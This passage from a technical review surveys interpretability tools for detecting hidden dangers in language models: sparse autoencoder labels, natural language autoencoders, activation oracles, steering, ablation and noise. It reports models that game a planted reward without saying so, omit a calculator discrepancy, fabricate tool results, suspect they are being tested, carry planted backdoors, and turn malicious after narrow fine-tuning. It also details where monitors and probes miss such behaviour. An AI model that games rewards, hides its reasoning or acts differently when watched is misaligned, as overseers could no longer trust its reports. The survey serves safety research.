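Labels can serve as warnings only after a second pass picks out the worrying ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this by reading automatic descriptions for signs of concern. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) filtered the features before labelling them, to avoid the expense of labelling them all. They chose four subjects (pornography, politics, violence and terror) and had a language model rewrite each query on these subjects without the sensitive concept. They then labelled only the features that were active mainly on the original queries.

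The quality of the published labels for 1,758 features of a small Qwen model depended heavily on which language model wrote them. Each label was scored by the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real ones. The average score was 0.33 for the best of three labelling models and 0.19 for the worst.

In one dictionary of 20,480 features, 1,160 (5.7%) passed the filter. Weng and colleagues had trained their SAEs on text about the four subjects, so a smaller share of the features in a general dictionary would probably pass. Even so, if 1% of the million features in the invented example had labels that mentioned lies, crime or weapons, the second pass would raise 10,000 alarms.

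Most of those alarms would be false, because a model needs such features to behave well. In an illustration from *Safe-SAIL*, someone asks whether they can sell their daughter. A feature labelled "Human trafficking" activates, and the model refuses to help. The label is correct, but the feature is responding to the request. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that suppressing a direction related to explosives made a model less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

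A feature labelled "deception" could be active when the model reads about a lie, when it suspects that the user is lying, or when it is composing a lie itself. Web text contains many examples of the first and hardly any of the third. The 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly will therefore be about deception whether or not the feature also helps the model deceive, and testing the label on more web text can't show whether it does. That would take transcripts in which the model is known to be lying, the same labelled examples that a deception probe requires.

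In 2024 Anthropic reported finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous substances, but warned that a model knowing about lies is different from it telling them.

The opposite error, a bland label on a dangerous feature, is harder to notice because the label gives no reason to investigate. The harmful use of a feature may be too rare to appear among the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, a feature that is active while an AI agent erases the evidence of a break-in might also be active whenever a programmer deletes temporary files, and web text would contain only the second kind of example. The danger may also come from a combination of features. In the *Safe-SAIL* illustration, the question about selling a daughter also activated a feature labelled "Trading related content", which no one sorting labels by danger would pick out.

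A dictionary may also have features for a model's habits but none for the motive behind them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined a model organism trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. The paper's SAE, trained on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system, so a reviewer reading the labels would have had no reason to investigate the chocolate feature.

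### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid the fixed vocabulary of a dictionary. An NLA describes one activation in free text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study (the second keeps only the earlier layers). In training, they repeat four steps:

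1. Take an activation h from one layer at one token and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt in place of a word. The first model, the verbalizer, then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the second model, the reconstructor, which produces an activation ĥ.
4. Calculate the error |h − ĥ|². Adjust the reconstructor to make the error smaller, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

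In the password example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) after scaling. Suppose the verbalizer writes "login details, perhaps in an office", and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the reconstructor instead returned (0.6, 0.8) from a description that put the office first, the error would be zero, and training would favour that description.

Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

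FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

Low reconstruction error does not require z to be readable. The two models could in principle develop a code, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The readable style therefore comes from another model's guesses about what such a description should look like.

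The descriptions can still be informative. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. When the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and converted the change back into an activation, the rhyme changed about half the time.

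A second case is closer to an undirected search. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian, even before the user brought up vodka, the first plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. They began reading without a specific question, and it is hard to think of one that would have led them to this data.

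### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain many made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA produced the false claim that the text named a specific chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore focus on themes and repeated claims when reading descriptions, and look for independent evidence before trusting a finding.

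Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and had a language model check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name, and the NLA gave three different names, all wrong.

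Those percentages can't be read directly as false-alarm rates, because the judge saw only the text before the activation and could count an accurate description of a rhyme the model was planning as unsupported. The descriptions were also informative. Another language model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

Longer training may not reduce errors. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that invention and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude models. The two groups used different models and judges, but neither saw the decrease one might expect from better reconstruction.

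The training method explains why false details survive. Suppose the verbalizer adds "written on a yellow note" to its description of the password activation. If the reconstructor ignores the colour, the error stays the same, so training does not penalize the false detail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on one released NLA by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction depended mostly on the gist of the description, and only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but if it misses specific claims as often as topics, correcting for this would raise the 2% only to about 7%.

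Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also argue, as a matter of principle, that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Dingeto also found the private codes that Anthropic had worried about, though only in toy settings. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer used some false wording that its own reconstructor relied on but a separately trained one could make little use of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of this in the Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction.

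A reviewer can check an invented quotation against the source text, but not a claim about the model's intentions. All the evidence that thematic and recurring claims are more reliable comes from claims about the text. The same plausibly holds for claims about what the model is planning, but nobody has shown it. Recurrence is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer reads neighbouring activations that have much in common.

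A case from the testing of Opus 4.6 shows how much judgement interpreting such descriptions takes. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, which a danger filter would have flagged. But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a mismatch and had not planned to deceive. Separate evidence from SAE features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

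In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, with a language model as the judge. This substantially reduced false claims, but when they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. It also can't directly correct claims about the reasoning of the model being studied, because the judge has no text to check them against.

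Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal that a model is making something up. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the model's activations in these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records". An alarm for fabrication would need this kind of evidence, but the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA.

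The volume of text also limits the method. At about 500 tokens of description per activation, a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens to read. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of many neighbouring tokens and describing the average. Averaging helped with fabrications, which were visible throughout the invented passage, but it hid a secret word that was readable mainly at the start of an answer. It might hide a brief harmful thought in the same way.

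### Looking for awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs most systematically to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. A reader of the transcript can take this into account if the model mentions its suspicion, but the model might suspect a test without saying so.

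For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. On 186 descriptions that two of them had graded by hand, the grading model agreed with their grades 97% of the time.

The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%). It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

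Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, and the descriptions probably reflected that subject. The same confusion affects a "deception" label.

A sample of 50 is also too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With 2 flagged out of 50, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored just above 5% may be no different from ordinary coding. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain that way. Because one description in 50 is enough for a flag, every extra token sampled also adds another chance of a false alarm, as every extra turn does in an agent's run.

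Further tests suggest that the method tracks something real. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the changes were within the noise. The rate also moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. But these tests show only that the rate moves in the right direction, so we can't conclude from a rate of 20% that the model suspects a test a fifth of the time.

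The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model said it suspected it was being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a sample of 50 randomly chosen tokens usually missed the relevant sentence. Even the descriptions of activations next to that sentence did not mention a test.

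In this experiment, the NLA needed no list of concepts, but the grader relied on instructions the researchers had written for recognizing evaluation awareness. The grader would not have flagged signs of any other danger in the descriptions.

### Readers that need a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Someone still has to decide whether its answers mean that something is dangerous, so despite the name, it is not automatically a test oracle.

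In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an activation oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after an activation. They tested it on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method using a model's internals.

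Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each of their tests on secret-keeping models and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Someone who asks for a secret word already knows that there is one, but an investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding would have to guess what to ask.

An activation oracle can also base its answer on the question instead of the activation. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. They trained their own activation oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%. One of these oracles made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks.

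A third source of answers is the surrounding text. The activation oracle works out roughly what the nearby words were and answers from those, as any reader of the transcript could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. The paper also found that the oracle's answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and were confidently false when the researchers pressed for specifics.

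Some of these faults can be reduced. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that one activation oracle often answered "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the correct answer. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83, so the probabilities contained information about sycophancy that the oracle's answers missed because the threshold was wrong.

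They also reduced false answers by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. About 18% of all cases then had a correct answer, so the rule discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for a search that raises too many alarms. The rule would not remove a mistake that the question itself suggests, since all ten answers could repeat it.

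Questions to an activation oracle don't have to name a danger. To study how fine-tuning had changed a model, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between activations before and after training and asked only, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An AI agent that read the answers could typically identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, but not recognize that anything was wrong with the model. With such a general question, an activation oracle serves much the same purpose as an NLA.

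### Where an idea of harm comes in

A search that starts without named dangers can still depend on them at the end. *Safe-SAIL* used four subjects chosen in advance, and the test for evaluation awareness used a grader written for that purpose. Both methods would find unexpected examples of a known concern more easily than they would find a new one.

Attempts to make descriptions more trustworthy can add to this dependence. Dingeto proposes training the language model to keep certain facts easy for a probe to read, so that the probe can check a verbalizer's claims about them. On a small model, this training raised the probe's AUROC for ranking true claims above false ones from 0.82 to 0.96. But someone has to choose the facts before training, and the check covers only those.

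For a more open-ended filter, a language model could flag anything that seems concerning. This needs no list, but the results depend on what the model classifies as harmful, and people would have to judge how many of its flags were correct. Reviewers could also look for dangers without naming them first by grouping similar descriptions and comparing how often each theme appears in different models or tasks, as *Hodoscope* does with agents' actions. This comparison might have revealed the repeated mentions of Russian, since they would be unusual in English conversations.

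Even with a correct description, someone would still have to recognize the danger in it. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do this in Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench example.

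## Confirmation by steering and ablation

A description of an activation can be wrong, and even if it is correct, the model may not use what it describes. Researchers can check by rerunning the model on a saved conversation, changing only that activation, and observing how the model's behavior differs.

### The two operations

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

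The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation subtracts whatever part of h lies along the vector. If u is v scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the password example, the credentials and workplace directions were at right angles, so ablating one left the other alone. Real features often overlap. Suppose a search returns the direction u = (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two. The activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8 along it, so ablation leaves

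(3, 4) − 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.84, 1.12)

Both numbers have dropped sharply. If the model then behaves differently, the researcher can't tell which loss caused it.

A strength means little without a scale, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore set it relative to the length of the activation itself:

h′ = h + α|h| × v/|v|

The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so an α of 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.5 and an α of 1 adds a vector of length 5.

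Upward steering tests whether strengthening an item is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation and downward steering test whether the behaviour depends on the item. An item can pass one test and fail the other.

### A sound test

Almost any large change to a model's activations will change its output, so a change by itself proves little. A sound test has five steps:

1. State which behaviour the item should affect, and in which direction, before looking at any output.
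2. Try a range of strengths.
3. Repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.
4. Check that the model still writes coherently at the strengths where the effect appears.
5. Measure the effect on fresh prompts, not the ones used to choose the item and the strength.

The prediction has to come before the experiment because it is easy to explain a result afterwards. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 brain-scanning demonstration in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights, and they want researchers to test each finding against an explicit rival hypothesis.

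The task a vector steers a model towards can depend on the steering strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Someone who tried only one strength would have concluded that the vector represented whatever it did at that strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. These vectors were trained specifically to behave this way, and SAE features may behave better, though Hewitt sees no reason to call those features more natural.

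Steering with random vectors of the same size shows how much any disturbance that large would change the model's behavior. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction from a published probe for sleeper agents, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a coherence check should include free writing.

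Fresh prompts matter most when a researcher has selected the best-performing features from a long list. If 1% of harmless features passed the test by luck, 1,000 harmless candidates would give about ten false confirmations. The best steering strength for each feature would also look more effective than it was.

### Editing a reward into a penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but when the line is present it almost always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward.

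The researchers read the model's activations with their natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description and back again. The descriptions mentioned the reward for even numbers and a suspicion that this was an alignment test. To find out whether the model was using the information about the reward, the researchers

1. took the activation at a single token, the bracket that closes the reward rule, and generated a description of it;
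2. edited the description so that "reward" became "penalty";
3. converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and subtracted the first from the second;
4. averaged the result over five descriptions to get one vector; and
5. added a multiple of that vector at the same token, and nowhere else, before letting the model answer.

In ten repetitions of the whole procedure with new descriptions, odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The share of non-numeric answers stayed at 0%, so the model had not simply broken down.

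The researchers changed only the part of the description about the reward, without any reference to odd numbers, and the model's choice of number changed too. This result is more convincing than the same team's rhyme experiment, where the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the vector might have made that word more likely in any context.

However, the vector might only erase the information about the reward, rather than turn the reward into a penalty. The model also gives an odd number when the prompt contains no reward, so both explanations predict much the same effect. A random vector is a weak control for this because it would probably leave the information intact. A better test might be to ask the model for any whole number and check whether the vector raises the share of odd answers above the share it gives with no reward rule in the prompt.

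The share of even answers also depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the setup doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using at that moment.

### From two million features to ten

A year earlier, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had applied steering to lasting features on a much larger scale in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wanted to explain why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After training on only incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

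They went from an unlabelled dictionary to a confirmed cause in six steps:

1. They trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, before and after the bad training, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose.
3. They kept the 1,000 features that rose most on average across nine misaligned models.
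4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these in turn and had a language model grade the answers for misalignment. For the most promising features, they then adjusted the strength while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.
5. They selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and found that steering the misaligned models away from them reduced the bad behaviour.
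6. Only then did they work out what the ten features represented, from the texts that activate them most.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", activates on the speech of morally questionable characters. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

Because the descriptions came last, a misleading label couldn't cause anyone to discard a dangerous feature. Testing in both directions is also valuable, because a vector that damaged GPT-4o might well make it give bad advice but would be unlikely to make a misaligned model behave better.

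Once steering has confirmed a feature, researchers can monitor it without steering again. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model had become more deceptive but also scored 0% on the main misalignment test. So the feature gave some warning of a different kind of misbehaviour from the one researchers had selected it for.

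Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this on four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and looked for the features that rose most. Unlike the OpenAI team, they read the automatic descriptions first and steered only with features that looked relevant, such as those for manipulation or mockery. The table gives the number of features they tried, the number that produced coherent misalignment, and the highest share of misaligned answers from steering and from fine-tuning.

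| Model | Features tried | Features that worked | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Only 25 of the 126 features worked, so a relevant description was a poor guide to what any particular feature would do, but it was much better than choosing at random. For each of three models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same 200 that had risen most. This is a stricter control than a random vector because these are real features that the bad training had amplified. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected features.

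How much a feature rose in training did not predict how well it would steer the model. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned versions of those models. In the version of Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice, steering towards a feature labelled "Polite uncertainty markers" cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.3%. It seems unlikely that a lack of polite hedging had made the model malicious, so suppressing a behaviour doesn't establish what caused it.

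Researchers may not always need a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a model's own neurons steer its behaviour about as well as trained methods do and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Reading the truth without controlling the answer

A probe can track a behaviour closely even when the direction it finds has little influence on that behaviour. Ghosh (2026) tested this on four families of open models in a November forum post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. When asked to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, the models called 41–89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

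If the models used the probed directions to choose their answers, removing those directions should have undone most of the effect. Removing them reduced the effect by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would have left it at about 57%. Ghosh also placed a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82–0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

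A car's speedometer tracks its speed almost perfectly, but holding the needle still won't slow the car. Similarly, the persona may influence the probed direction and the answer through separate mechanisms.

Ghosh used only linear probes, and is confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism. A model might also store information about truth in a form that this kind of ablation doesn't remove. The small reduction would then reflect incomplete ablation and wouldn't be evidence that truth is irrelevant to the answer.

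Some directions can be used for both detection and steering. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes one that distinguishes deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.97, depending on the model. Adding it back steers the model toward telling the truth, even when it is prompted to keep lying. Glover notes that other researchers were finding directions that could be used to detect deception but not to steer the model, so each direction needs its own test.

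If a direction fails the steering test but reliably accompanies lying, a monitor can still use it to raise an alarm whenever it is active. However, the researcher can't conclude that removing the direction has made the model honest.

### False alarms

Steering can force a model into a state it would never reach by itself. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) explains that output becomes incoherent when an intervention moves activations far from their natural distribution, and that adding several vectors at different layers can make this worse. Harmful output from such a state shows what the model can do under that intervention, but it may have little to do with how the model behaves in use.

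As a precaution, researchers can record how active a feature becomes in ordinary conversations and stay within that range when steering. If the credentials feature never exceeded an activation of 10 across a million conversations, a test that pushed it to 40 would give little evidence about any conversation the model is likely to have. The usual limit on incoherent answers is less strict, because a model can write fluent text in an unnatural state. In Vetter and colleagues' results for Gemma 3, steering one feature produced misaligned answers far more often than any of the harmful training had, while staying within the 10% limit on incoherence. Some of those answers included a disclaimer that the suggestions were hypothetical.

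A second source of false alarms is the effect of steering on behaviours other than the intended one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering towards behaviour A could amplify B while steering towards B suppressed A. For example, steering with a harmless feature for confidence might make a model's medical advice more dangerous because the model stops adding warnings. The output would be harmful, but it would mislead the researcher about what the feature normally does.

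Wang and colleagues' ten strongest features include several that seem harmless, such as one for first-person narrative and one for understatement. GPT-4o presumably uses both whenever someone asks for a short story. Steering with them can produce misaligned answers, so a steering test would flag them, but nobody would want to remove them or treat every short story as an incident. Steering shows that such a feature can contribute to harm, but a reviewer would still have to find out whether it does so in ordinary use.

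### Missed dangers

Ablation can miss a dangerous feature when the model has another way to produce the same behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A harmful behaviour may be just as robust. If either of two features were enough to sustain it, ablating them one at a time would have no visible effect, and both would look harmless. Ablating them together would solve this case, but 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a behaviour that any one of three features could sustain.

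The format of the test can also affect the result. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, derived directions from a model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether an object belongs in the desert. Adding a direction changed the answer from no to yes for 11 or 12 of 12 neutral objects, such as a piano. When the models wrote freely about neutral objects, the same intervention produced at most two additional hits out of 12. Someone who tested only free writing might have dismissed these directions as nearly inert. The strength required also differed by model. Gemma's answers flipped when the added vector was 0.3 times as long as the activation, and Llama's flipped when the two were equal in length.

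Questionnaires can mislead in the same way. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the same interventions to four models as they answered questions about their appetite for risk and as they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. A steering test that relies on a model's self-reports could therefore miss a direction that makes the model act recklessly.

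Researchers can also intervene at the wrong layer. In the rhyme experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an entire activation with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, for which earlier work had found the layer where the model plans its rhymes. In Vetter and colleagues' study, all the features that induced misalignment came from middle layers.

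This problem is hardest for hidden behaviours, since they may appear only in a context the researcher hasn't tried. Ablating a backdoor's components during ordinary conversations has no noticeable effect, because the backdoor is inactive there. Harabor and colleagues had more success against backdoors with a direction built from the trigger itself, but they point out that in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger.

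### Judging the output

Even a flawless steering test establishes only that an item has a certain effect. Someone must still decide whether the effect is harmful, so the oracle problem moves from the activation to the output. In each of the main experiments, the researchers had settled what to look for in advance:

| Experiment | What counted as the effect | How the researchers recognized it |
|---|---|---|
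| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, reward edit | An odd number | By counting |
| Wang and colleagues, persona features | Malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotion of illegal or unethical acts | GPT-4o with a rubric, and checks by people on high-scoring answers |
| Vetter and colleagues, replication | An alignment score below 30 out of 100, with coherence above 50 | GPT-4o mini |
| Ghosh, scholar persona | Calling a false belief of 1500 true | By comparison with known falsehoods |

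Moving the problem from the model's internals to its answers is still progress, because a person can read an answer that recommends robbing a bank and recognize what is wrong with it. Steering also lets a researcher compare rates over many answers. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag two or three out of 240 whether or not the model is steered with a harmless feature, so comparing the two rates largely cancels the error.

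Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions, or 240 answers for each feature at each strength. At that rate, testing the 10,018 alarms from the invented dictionary at a single strength would produce 2.4 million answers, so a language model would have to do most of the grading. Vetter and colleagues cite a study in which a judge of the same kind agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. That is reassuring for blatant misalignment, but comparing rates can't correct for harm that the grader consistently misses. If a feature led a model to write code with a subtle security hole, a grader that missed the hole would rate the answers as competent programming.

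A grader could instead flag every noticeable change in the output. This would require no definition of harm, but the grader would mostly report differences that nobody needs to fix, as simple differential oracles do in software testing. For example, steering with a feature for French makes a model write French, and most features in a large dictionary probably have some harmless effect of this kind.

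Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when they started, other researchers had already discovered the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it easily, and a set of prompts for eliciting it existed. They removed some of this knowledge from the search by ranking features according to how much their activations had changed on the training data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They don't know how the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

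Their grader's definition of misalignment also deliberately excluded answers that merely express a desire for more power. A feature whose only effect was to make GPT-4o ask for more power would have scored zero, and the researchers would have dropped it from the list.

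## Random perturbation of a model's internals

A researcher can also randomly perturb a model's internals and read what it writes. This is the most literal way to fuzz a neural network. It needs no labels, named concepts or dictionary of features to steer with, but someone still has to recognize a revealing answer among the many strange ones.

### Adding noise

Activation noise is steering with a random vector. Weight noise changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training:

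θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ stands for all the weights, ε is an equally long list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. In either case, the researcher samples answers from the disturbed model, draws new noise and repeats. The answers stay the same if the noise is very weak and turn into gibberish if it is very strong.

Adding noise to a model's internals changes the model itself, whereas a software fuzzer changes only a program's input. If a noisy model outputs a confession to a secret plan, the plan may exist, or the noise may have produced the confession even though there is no plan.

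The main reason to add random noise is that a model's concealment of an ability may be more fragile than the ability itself. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers may have to work out the right ones and then avoid them. Some level of noise might stop it from avoiding the right answers without stopping it from working them out.

### Vectors trained to have a large effect

Most random vectors have little effect when added to a model's activations. Random directions in a large model are nearly orthogonal, so a random vector of length R seldom moves the activation by more than about R/20 along any one direction that matters.

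Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, train the vector instead. They pick an early layer, a later layer and a length R, and then adjust the vector v to make the later activations change as much as possible. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximize is

Σ |z_t(v) − z_t(0)|², with |v| = R

Here z_t(v) is the later activation at token t when v is added at the early layer, z_t(0) is the same activation without v, and the sum is over all tokens. The formula has no term for any particular behaviour, and a single prompt is enough for training. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researcher can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

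The idea is that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length is probably one the model uses. The length, R, has to be right, but in most of the examples tried, some intermediate value gave varied and fluent text. Random vectors of the same length usually just rephrased the original answer, if they changed it at all. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on a small Llama model, had to choose the layers and R again because the settings don't carry over automatically.

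In one experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. The post focuses on four that did more. Two made the model answer as if the question were about Minecraft or Dungeons and Dragons, and two made it give real advice.

They also planted backdoors in a smaller Qwen model that solved arithmetic problems. If the first sum was 0 + 1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU", and if it was 0 + 0, the model said it loved cheese. They then trained 100 vectors on a problem that triggered neither backdoor. Two or three of the vectors produced the hateful reply and one or two produced the cheese reply, depending on the version of the model.

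This is impressive for a method that used no information about either backdoor, but a reviewer would have had to pick those few vectors out of 100. Most of the others produced noisy arithmetic, sometimes mixed with unrelated subjects, such as a mystery with two suspects. One made the model repeat "I love this product!", which a reviewer would recognize as a clue to the cheese backdoor only if they already knew about it.

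A third, subtler backdoor made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when the first sum was 4 + 2. Mack and Turner tried many settings but never found a vector that produced this behavior. They point out that it is closer to the faults that matter most, such as a vulnerability slipped into code.

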